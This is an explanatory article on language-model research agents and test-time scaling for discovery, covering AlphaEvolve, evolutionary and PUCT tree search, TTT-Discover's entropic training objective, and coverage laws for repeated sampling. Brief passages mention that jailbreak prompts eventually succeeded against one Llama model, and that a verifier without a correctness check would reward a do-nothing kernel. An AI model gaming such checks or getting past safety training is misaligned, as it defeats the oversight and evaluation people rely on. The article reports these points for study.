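# Can Language Models Speed Up AI Research? Research Agents and the Evidence on Test-Time Scaling for Discovery

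## What is automated AI research, and what does test-time scaling mean?

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems, from choosing ideas to analysing experiments. Nearly all of it takes place on computers. Researchers write code, use it to train or change a model, measure how the model performs and revise the code. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also write code. With tools such as a terminal for running programs or a search engine for finding papers, a language model can carry out research steps by itself. Such a system is called a research agent. Automated AI research means using research agents for some or all of AI research and development.

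Companies that build AI already work this way to some degree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In September 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI had reached a milestone in research automation, with agents taking on complex tasks and accelerating experiments across its research teams. These facts don't measure the speed of research, since writing code is only part of the job.

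### The stages of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into four stages. In the first, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to prioritise. An idea might be a technique that could improve performance, a guess about how a model will behave on a new test, or a suspected cause of odd behaviour. To automate this stage, a model would have to both propose ideas and rank them. Chan and colleagues cite some early evidence on ranking from an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

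The next step is designing an experiment, which in this field mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. An agent that automates this step takes an idea described in words and returns a program that tests it. Coding agents have made this the most familiar step.

Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but for a large training run, engineers have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in while it runs, often guided by rules of thumb. Automating this would mean having an agent monitor the run and repair faults, and Chan and colleagues found little data on how well current systems do that. The last stage, analysis, turns measurements into conclusions and new ideas. Models already draw the charts and pick out patterns across runs. To automate the stage fully, they would also have to judge whether an apparent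 improvement is real and decide what to try next.

Automation therefore ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI agents carrying out every stage. As agents take over some tasks, people may move to new ones, such as checking that an agent designed and ran its experiments correctly. There is more evidence on some stages than on others, because most benchmarks test software engineering and few test the choice of ideas.

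Efforts to automate research are older than language models. *The more you automate, the less you see* traces them to systems such as the "Robot Scientist" of King and colleagues, which identified functional genes in yeast by itself. Recent work starts with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from December 2023, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). FunSearch paired a language model with a program that scored its output. Using about a million samples, it found a larger "cap set" in eight dimensions than anyone had known. A cap set is a collection of points in a finite grid, no three of them in a line. People had posed the problem and written the scoring program. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system of the same name that aimed to automate the whole research process within machine learning.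 It generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote the paper and reviewed it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind returned to the FunSearch design with stronger models, in a system described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve could rework whole files of several hundred lines. AlphaEvolve also needed thousands of samples rather than millions, and it found improvements to the software that trains Google's own language models.

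### Test-time scaling

Developers can use more computing power to improve a language model's results at two points. They can train it for longer, with more data and more parameters, which is expensive but happens once and helps with every later task. Or they can let the model do more computation on each problem it is given, which is called test-time scaling. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the interest in test-time scaling partly to the expense of training ever larger models and the limited supply of human-written data.

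The extra computing can go into longer reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before giving its answer. Developers train for this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right. The trained model then sets the length of its own reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this approach well known.

Test-time compute can also go into generating more candidates in parallel. A candidate is one proposed solution, such as a program, a mathematical construction or a hypothesis. The model attempts the same problem many times independently, and a selection step picks one of the results. Zhang and colleagues point out that this succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and the selection step finds it. One simple selection rule is a vote, which returns the most common answer. Voting works for exam questions,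 but in research the good candidate is likely to be rare, so a vote would discard it.

The remaining form, repeated refinement, uses the computing on a chain of attempts. If n_t is the draft at step t and p is the problem, the next draft is n_(t+1) = R(n_t, p), where R is a call to the model with the old draft in the prompt, often together with an error message or a score. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for using more computing on individual answers in this way, because independent sampling takes a great deal of computing once the only problems left are ones the model rarely solves.

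Systems built for discovery usually combine these forms of test-time scaling. AlphaEvolve keeps a store of scored programs, shows some of the promising ones to a language model and asks it for changes. It runs many of these requests in parallel. This is evolutionary search, and the model may also reason at length within each request.

Sources differ on whether "test-time scaling" includes further training of the model. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) limits the term to methods that leave the model's weights, the numbers set in training, unchanged. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) keep training the model while it works on a single problem, at a cost of about $500 per run. The broader definition, which includes such training, is more useful here because both approaches run extra computation at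 the time of use to seek a better result.

### Verifiers

A system that generates thousands of candidates needs a verifier, which is a program, test or judge that accepts, rejects or scores each one. Some verifiers are much more reliable than others, and proof checkers are among the most reliable. A proof checker tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against the rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the theorem holds as stated, and the main remaining worry is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. However, a proof checker only accepts or rejects, so it doesn't measure how close a failed proof came to being correct.

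A timer for code gives a graded score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used one to search for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI on graphics processors. Their verifier ran each candidate on a fixed set of inputs and gave a higher score for a shorter average running time. It gave zero to any kernel that failed a correctness check or ran out of time. Without the correctness check, a kernel that computed nothing would score highest. Passing the check may not make a kernel reliable in full-scale use. The organisers of the kernel competition reviewed the winning code and noted that it stored numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed but which could make calculations unstable.

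Human referees can judge work that no program can score, but they are slower and less consistent. For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One of the three scored above the average acceptance threshold, at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. They also cite a 2021 experiment on how far human conference reviewers agree with one another. Reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that other reviewers rejected, and rejected 52% of the papers that other reviewers accepted.

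Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer from a language model, and its errors went in the opposite direction from those of human reviewers. On conference papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. Averaged over accepted and rejected papers, the automated reviewer and human reviewers were both 66% accurate. The difference in their errors still matters a lot for a search, because an agent that can produce hundreds of papers will accumulate many false positives, or wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, if the reviewer is lenient.

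The computing time needed to score each sample also limits the search. FunSearch had to score each one within about 20 minutes on one processor because it had so many to score. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples, so it can use on the order of 100 hours of computing for each one.

### What counts as a discovery

Given a verifier that returns a number, Yuksekgonul and colleagues can define discovery exactly. Let s be a candidate, R(s) its score, and r_sota the score of the best solution known so far ("sota" is short for "state of the art"). A discovery is the event of finding an s such that

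R(s) > r_sota

and the larger the gap, the more significant the discovery. On one type of graphics processor the best human kernel in the competition took 1,371 microseconds and theirs took 1,161, which makes it a discovery. On a problem about mathematical inequalities, where a higher number was better, they reached 0.959 against a known 0.961. By their own definition they had discovered nothing.

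Only the best candidate counts under this definition, so a method can fail 25,000 times and still succeed if one attempt beats the record. Test-time scaling therefore suits such problems, since failed attempts only waste computing power.

The definition takes as given both the question and the function R that scores the answers. Novikov and colleagues say that in AlphaEvolve, a person defines the "what" and the system works out the "how". Most of its mathematical discoveries concerned open problems that two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, had suggested and helped to formulate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the scoring function too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would steer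 the system towards valid solutions. Anthropic describes a similar division of work among its own staff: new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on, a decision that comes before any search for R(s) > r_sota.

A higher score does not guarantee progress on what people care about, either. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on one dataset. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, cautioned that such gains may not always bring new biological insight.

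The definition also doesn't require the idea behind a better score to be new. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) hold in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that a scientific idea needs both novelty and value. The competition's organisers found that the record-breaking kernel used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but executed it better. This omission hardly matters for the speed of AI development, since a faster kernel saves the same amount of computing whether or not its strategy is original. Who chooses the questions matters far more, because if people must still find every problem and write every scoring function, their work will limit the pace of research however fast the search runs.

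### The argument in three steps

The argument that AI could speed up its own development has three steps. Search with language models finds improvements that people had missed, some of those improvements are to AI itself, and better AI makes for better search. In this software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI then does more or better research. Anthropic has described where the loop might lead in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026): each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement."

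AlphaEvolve is an early example of every step. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed several months for the same tuning according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

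The evidence for the third step is mixed. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small language model, which fits the argument. But the earlier FunSearch showed no benefit from larger models, so a stronger model helps only if the search around it can use the extra ability.

A 1% saving is small, shortening a 100-day training run by one day. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. So a loop of this kind existed by 2025, but it was slow. The improvements would have to become larger or much more frequent to speed up AI development a great deal. Chan and colleagues consider at least some acceleration plausible, but say that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work could hold it back.

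## How do language models search for a discovery?

Search with a language model repeats a cycle in which the model writes a candidate, a verifier scores it, and a rule determines what the model sees next. Simple and complex methods differ mostly in that rule.

A GPU kernel is a good example because its score is just a speed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues entered a competition, after it had ended, to write a kernel for triangular matrix multiplication, a core operation in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can score a kernel by the number of times it could run in one second. A kernel that takes 2,000 microseconds then scores 500, and a kernel with wrong output scores 0.

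### Best-of-N

The simplest search is Best-of-N, which draws N independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In symbols,

a_i ~ π_θ(· | d), for i = 1, …, N

where d is the description of the task, π_θ is the language model with weights θ, and a_i is its i-th response, containing some reasoning and a kernel. The prompt could also include the fastest known kernel. Yuksekgonul and colleagues usually leave it out, because it might tie the model to one design when a very different one could end up faster.

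The weakness of Best-of-N is that no attempt builds on another. Suppose a record kernel needs three separate optimisations, and each turns up independently in one response out of 20. Only one response in 8,000 will contain all three. A search that saved a kernel with the first optimisation, then had the model add the second and then the third, would need about 20 attempts per step, or 60 in all. This assumes that each optimisation speeds up the kernel by itself. If the kernel gets faster only when it has all three, the score doesn't reflect partial progress and saving intermediate kernels doesn't help.

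### Reusing earlier candidates

To build on earlier work, a search keeps an archive H of scored candidates. On each attempt it picks a starting kernel s_i from the archive, asks the model to improve it, and adds the new kernel s'_i with its score r_i:

s_i ~ reuse(H_i), a_i ~ π_θ(· | d, s_i), H_(i+1) = H_i ∪ {(s'_i, r_i)}

The search now depends heavily on the "reuse" rule, which picks the kernel to start from. Hill climbing, the obvious choice, always starts from the fastest kernel and easily gets stuck. The fastest kernel may use a memory layout that leaves no room for improvement, while a slower kernel with a better layout would overtake it after two more edits.

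*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source search system, therefore gives every kernel some chance of being selected. One rule ranks the candidates from best to worst and selects the candidate at rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). With three kernels and α = 1, the chances are 55%, 27% and 18%. With α = 2, they are 73%, 18% and 8%. At α = 0 all three are equally likely, and as α grows the rule approaches hill climbing. Another rule multiplies a measure of the candidate's score by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children the candidate already has. A kernel with nine children gets a tenth of the weight it would have had with none.

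### Evolutionary search in AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary search adds results, error messages and other information from earlier attempts to the prompt, and uses methods to keep the archive of attempts varied. AlphaEvolve is the best-known example.

Besides the scoring function, the user supplies a working program and marks the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. A marked block can be a whole kernel or a single decision inside one. For the matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve rewrite only the rule for cutting the matrices into tiles, the smaller pieces that the chip handles one at a time. The best tile size depends on factors such as the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. Tiling doesn't change the underlying calculation, so the candidates stayed correct by construction. The team collected real matrix shapes from people who used the kernel,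 scored candidates on half of them, and used the other half to check that the winning rule worked on new shapes.

AlphaEvolve starts each round by drawing programs from its database, one as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations, code or a research paper. The prompt's wording can vary at random from round to round. A language model can also write extra instructions for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.

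The model replies with edits, each of which quotes a segment of the parent's code exactly and gives its replacement. If the program is short, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite all of it instead. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to make a child program, scores it and returns promising children to the database. It can score programs in stages of increasing difficulty, so a kernel that fails on one small input never reaches the compute-intensive timing runs.

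AlphaEvolve divides its requests between a fast, cheap model and a slower, more capable one. The cheap model allows more attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* suggests that a weaker model may also help by adding variety, because different models propose different approaches.

#### What goes back into storage

Search systems disagree about what to do with failures. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, a kernel-search system from Intel, also store only kernels that run correctly, but they use the failures to guide later prompts. Their score is 0 for a kernel that doesn't compile and 0.1 for one that compiles but gives wrong output. A correct kernel gets

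0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speedup / target)

where the default target is twice the speed of a baseline in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A kernel 1.5 times as fast as the baseline scores 0.875. The formula has a ceiling, since a threefold and a fourfold speedup both score 1, so anyone hunting for a record has to set the target higher than the search is likely to reach.

If the database kept only the fastest kernels, it would soon fill with near copies of one design. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older techniques, MAP-Elites and islands. Novikov and colleagues say little about how they combined them, but papers on later systems give more detail.

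MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by kind and keeps the best one in each cell. Wiedemann and colleagues sort kernels by how they access memory, how far the algorithm departs from a direct translation of the PyTorch code, and how the parallel threads coordinate. Each feature has four levels, so the grid has 64 cells. A program that looks for patterns in the source code assigns each kernel to a cell, and the kernel enters if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the kernel already there. A kernel with an unusual algorithm that scores 300 can therefore stay in the grid alongside a conventional one that scores 500, and later edits may make it the faster of the two. The system also records which moves across the grid have raised the score and turns them into hints for the prompt, such as a suggestion to add shared-memory tiling.

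Somebody has to choose the grid's features in advance. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves ranking algorithms for search engines, uses the length of the code and how much its text differs from that of other programs. These features can be measured for any program, but two kernels of similar length can be fast for different reasons.

Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. *RankEvolve* gives each island its own grid and sends a fraction of the best programs to neighbouring islands at fixed intervals. *Kernel Foundry* (2026), a different system from Intel's despite the name, moves kernels between islands when progress stalls. Its islands concentrate on different kinds of optimisation, such as merging operations or improving memory access. Frequent migration spreads a useful trick quickly but makes the islands more alike. To keep them distinct,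 Lange and colleagues don't let an island's best program leave.

Lange and colleagues also filter out near-duplicate programs before testing. They convert each new program into a vector and compare it with the vectors of the other programs on its island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. For more variety, they sometimes have the model combine two stored programs instead of editing one.

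#### Getting more from each model call

A call to a language model often costs far more than testing one candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* addresses this with a search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best candidate it finds. One model call can lead to millions of trials. Wiedemann and colleagues do the equivalent for kernels with templates, in which the model can leave settings such as tile size open and list the values worth trying. Ordinary software then tests the combinations.

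### Tree search and the PUCT rule

Evolutionary systems contain many hand-made parts. Tree search replaces much of this with a single formula for choosing the parent. It treats the archive as a tree, in which each kernel branches from the one the model edited to make it. The formula, PUCT (roughly, "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees"), became well known through AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. In the version that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use in their system, TTT-Discover, each stored kernel s gets the value

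Q(s) + c × scale × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and the search expands the kernels with the highest values. To expand a kernel is to ask the model for new versions of it.

Q(s) is the best score among the kernels made directly from s. If the search hasn't expanded s yet, Q(s) is the score of s itself. AlphaZero used the average instead of the best, because a player needs moves that work out well in general. A search for one record kernel needs only one excellent result, so a kernel that led to 63 bad kernels and one excellent one should still get a high Q(s).

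P(s) depends on how a kernel's speed ranks among the M kernels in the archive. It is proportional to M for the fastest, M − 1 for the second fastest, and so on down to 1 for the slowest. This weighting reflects a guess that faster kernels are more likely to lead to even faster ones.

The last factor is the bonus for rarely tried kernels. T counts all expansions so far, and n(s) counts expansions of s and its descendants. The bonus for s shrinks each time the search expands s or one of its descendants, and slowly rises while the search expands other kernels, because T keeps growing. The constant c sets how much the bonus matters, and "scale" is the gap between the best and worst scores in the archive, which puts the bonus in the same units as Q.

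For a worked case, start with one kernel and expand 99 times, keeping two children each time. The archive then holds 199 kernels. Let the scores run from 100 to 500, so that scale is 400, and let c = 1. Three of the kernels might compare like this:

| Kernel | Own score | Kernels ranked above it | Expansions, n(s) | Q(s) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 19 | 490 | 2 | 492 |
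| B | 460 | 20 | 0 | 460 | 36 | 496 |
| C | 300 | 99 | 0 | 300 | 20 | 320 |

A is the fastest kernel in the archive, but the search picks B because 19 expansions in A's line have used up most of A's bonus. C is also untried, but it is too slow for its bonus to make up the difference. If B's best child then scored only 440, B's total would fall to about 458 and A would rank above B again.

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system with a simpler PUCT rule. It gives every candidate the same P and replaces Q with the candidate's own rank. Ranks make it easier to use one value of c for different tasks. They also remove an arbitrary choice about the score. For example, Google Cloud tells users of the commercial version of AlphaEvolve to submit running time with a minus sign (*AlphaEvolve API reference*),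 whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the inverse of running time. Both scores put the kernels in the same order, so the choice makes no difference to a rule based purely on ranks, but it does affect a rule that uses the size of the score.

The Google system can return to any earlier candidate when a line of edits stops improving, whereas beam search, an older method, discards the candidates it doesn't select at each level. Aygün and colleagues also combine ideas between searches. They ask a model to explain how two successful methods differ, put the explanation in a prompt, and start a new tree search with instructions to combine the best of both.

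### Test-time training in TTT-Discover

These methods all keep the model's weights fixed. After 10,000 attempts at a kernel, the archive and the prompts have improved, but the model would still answer the first prompt with the same sorts of kernels as at the start. TTT-Discover also trains the model on its attempts. In each step, PUCT picks eight kernels, the model writes 64 new versions of each, the verifier times all 512, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. After 50 steps and 25,600 attempts, the search returns the best kernel.

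To limit the cost, Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged. To keep the kernels varied, they never put a kernel in the same batch of eight as its ancestor or descendant, and they add only the best two of each 64 new kernels to the archive.

#### Why the average is the wrong aim

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model to raise its average reward. This suits a model that will serve many users, because every answer counts. But a search for one record-breaking kernel depends only on the best result, so training for the average can reward the wrong behaviour.

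Suppose the record is 500 runs per second and the model has two possible strategies. The cautious one reproduces the record every time, for an average score of 500. The risky one has a 1% chance per attempt of producing a kernel that scores 600 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of 6. Training to maximise the average score strongly favours the cautious strategy, even though it will never break the record and the risky one has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 512 attempts.

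Average reward also undervalues small gains at the frontier. An improvement from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds may take a breakthrough but raises the score only from 500 to 526.

#### The entropic objective

TTT-Discover instead maximises

J_β(θ) = E_s [ log E_a [ e^(β(s) R(s,a)) ] ]

Here s is a starting kernel, a is a response to it, R(s,a) is the score of the resulting kernel, and E is an average over starting kernels or responses. The exponential makes high scores count for much more than middling ones, and β controls how much more. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the same objective with the logarithm divided by β. In that form, the inner part becomes the average score as β approaches zero and the maximum score as β grows without limit.

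In training, each response gets a weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group)

The update makes a response more likely if w − 1 is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, three kernels made from the same parent might score 0, 2 and 3, measured in hundreds of runs per second to keep the exponents small. The first scores 0 because its output is wrong. With β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each by their average, 9.49, gives weights of 0.11, 0.78 and 2.12.

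| Score | Push under average reward (score minus mean) | Entropic push, β = 1 | Entropic push, β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.67 | −0.89 | −0.99 |
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.61 |
| 3 | +1.33 | +1.12 | +1.60 |

In the middle row, the kernel that scores 2 is above average, so ordinary training would make the model write more kernels like it. The entropic objective pushes the model away from it because there is a better kernel in the same group.

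The right β changes during a run. Early on, a few attempts may beat the rest by a wide margin, and a large β would let them dominate the update. Later the scores bunch together. If the three kernels scored 3.00, 3.02 and 3.03, a β of 1.9 would give them nearly equal weights and the model would learn almost nothing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore set β separately for each group. They first compute each attempt's share q_i of the total weight, and then choose β so that, for a group of G attempts,

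Σ q_i ln(G q_i) = ln 2

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it measures how far the shares are from equal. At ln 2, the shares are as uneven as they would be if half the group were ignored and the other half weighted equally. For the scores 0, 2 and 3, the equation gives β ≈ 1.9, the last column of the table. For 3.00, 3.02 and 3.03, it gives β ≈ 190 and the same pushes, so the model keeps learning from small improvements.

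*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* explains that only one β fits because the divergence rises steadily from zero as β grows, up to a limit of ln G if there is a single best attempt. If more than half the group tied for first place, no β would bring the divergence to ln 2, but exact ties are rare among running times.

The actual training code differs from the worked example in two ways. For each attempt, it computes the average in the denominator from only the other attempts in the group, and it subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. The method also needs graded scores, because if all 64 kernels in a group fail, they all score 0, every push is zero, and the model learns nothing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore limit the method to problems with continuous scores.

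Other systems combine search and training differently. *ThetaEvolve* trains the model during the search but chooses parents from an AlphaEvolve-style database, with a penalty for output that stagnates. *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop of parallel attempts and refinement. The histories of successful searches can then be used to train a model.

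### Memory, variety and cost

| Method | What it remembers | How it keeps variety | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing from one attempt to the next | Independent random draws | Nothing beyond N model calls and N tests |
| Simple reuse | Scored candidates | A chance for lower-ranked parents | Waiting for earlier results |
| Evolutionary search | Candidates, scores and feedback | Grids, islands, several models | Longer prompts and more design work |
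| Tree search with PUCT | Candidates, their ancestry and expansion counts | A bonus for candidates seldom tried | Waiting, and a constant to tune |
| TTT-Discover | An archive, plus what training has put into the weights | PUCT, unrelated parents in each batch, a limit on β | Training after every batch |

Search methods that make the same number of model calls can take different amounts of time. With enough machines, Best-of-N can test every kernel at once, but the other methods need results from one round before they can start the next. If each test takes an hour, 24 successive edits take a day, however many machines are free. Novikov and colleagues split slow tests across many machines for this reason.

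Testing can also require more resources than running the model. *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) points out that when a kernel belongs to a large application, a single test may need a lot of hardware and a long run, which makes an AlphaEvolve-style search impractical.

Search methods that keep their memory in the prompt can run out of space. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, its prompts grew so long that many responses hit the length limit before the model had finished. Storing lessons in the model's weights doesn't lengthen the prompt, but it requires a model the researcher can train, whereas prompt-based search works with any model available through a paid service. The training is also specific to one problem, so TTT-Discover starts again from the original model for a different kernel.

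## How far does repeated sampling go, and where does it stop?

In Best-of-N sampling, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it doesn't improve the verifier that has to pick it out.

### Coverage

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

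1 − (1 − p)^k

If the success rate p is 0.1%, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 700 attempts, a 95% chance takes about 3,000, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600. These numbers grow in proportion to 1/p, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts.

For a set of problems, coverage is the fraction for which at least one of the candidates drawn is correct. Researchers usually estimate it from one large batch. They draw N samples for a problem, count the C correct ones, and work out the chance that a random k of the N would include a correct one:

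1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The average of this number over all the problems is the coverage at k samples.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of maths and coding problems. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. In each attempt, the model spends a whole session exploring and editing the code, and the project's unit tests check whether the fix works. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

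These scores are out of date, since all the models are old. The experiments also showed that whether a small model with many attempts beats a large model with few depends on the task. For the same amount of computing, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on three sets of maths problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

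### Why average coverage rises slowly

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But Brown and colleagues found much slower progress when they averaged over many problems. Coverage c, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, roughly followed a power law in which −log c fell in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

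Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. Some problems have a very small p, and after the easy problems are out of the way, these determine the average. A made-up benchmark with four equally large groups of problems shows the effect:

| Samples per problem | Coverage at p = 10% | At p = 1% | At p = 0.1% | At p = 0.01% | Average |
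|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to almost fully solved within a hundredfold increase in samples. The average rises by only about 25 points for every tenfold increase, because each increase mainly makes the next group solvable.

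With a continuous spread of difficulty, the average can become an exact power law. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

Each halving of this failure rate takes about twice as many samples in total. On a single problem, each halving would take only a fixed number of extra samples. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). When b is 1/2, very hard problems are more common, and each halving takes four times as many samples.

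The explanation was tested on maths problems and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and each prompt. For one Llama model, however, the average failure rate on jailbreaks fell faster than a power law. Every jailbreak prompt succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the fall.

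Because problems vary in difficulty, the average success rate is a poor guide to how much repeated sampling will help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama 3 model solved problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. The actual success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much either. The success rates of this model and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, so the two tended to struggle with the same ones.

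### How fast the best score grows

Many discovery tasks have a numerical score, so the relevant quantity is the best of N scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score rises very slowly:

| Number of samples, N | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score from N independent attempts, measured in standard deviations above the mean, grows roughly as √(2 ln N) for large N. With 25,600 independent attempts, the number in a TTT-Discover run, it would reach about 4.1.

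If a model's kernels average 400 runs per second with a standard deviation of 40, the best of 100 would score about 500 and the best of 10,000 about 554. A million samples would add another 40 runs per second. Putting a better starting kernel in the prompt would add the same 40, however many samples were drawn, if it raised the average from 400 to 440. This is why reusing earlier candidates can be worth so much more than drawing extra ones.

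The same distribution gives the chance, p, of beating a record. If the record is four standard deviations above the model's average, p is about 1 in 32,000, and at five it is about 1 in 3.5 million. A modest rise in the record can therefore make a feasible search impractical.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. A kernel's speed has a physical limit, and many attempts fail and score zero. Other tasks may produce very high scores more often than a normal distribution would. If scores follow an exponential distribution, the best of 100 attempts is on average 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 8.8 above it. The gains from sampling therefore depend on how often extremely high scores occur, and a small trial has almost no data on them. If the scores are noisy, as they are for small training runs, part of the winning score is luck.

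### Ideas the model never proposes

If p is zero, coverage is zero for every k. Brown and colleagues saw zero coverage with Pythia, a family of open models. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from each model on a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any of the problems. They guessed that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

A language model usually gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. However, no realistic budget would be enough to find a solution with a probability of one in a trillion. It is also hard to tell from failures alone whether to continue. After 10,000 failures on one problem, one can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.03%. Another 10,000 attempts would probably succeed if p were 0.03%, but would almost certainly fail if it were one in a trillion.

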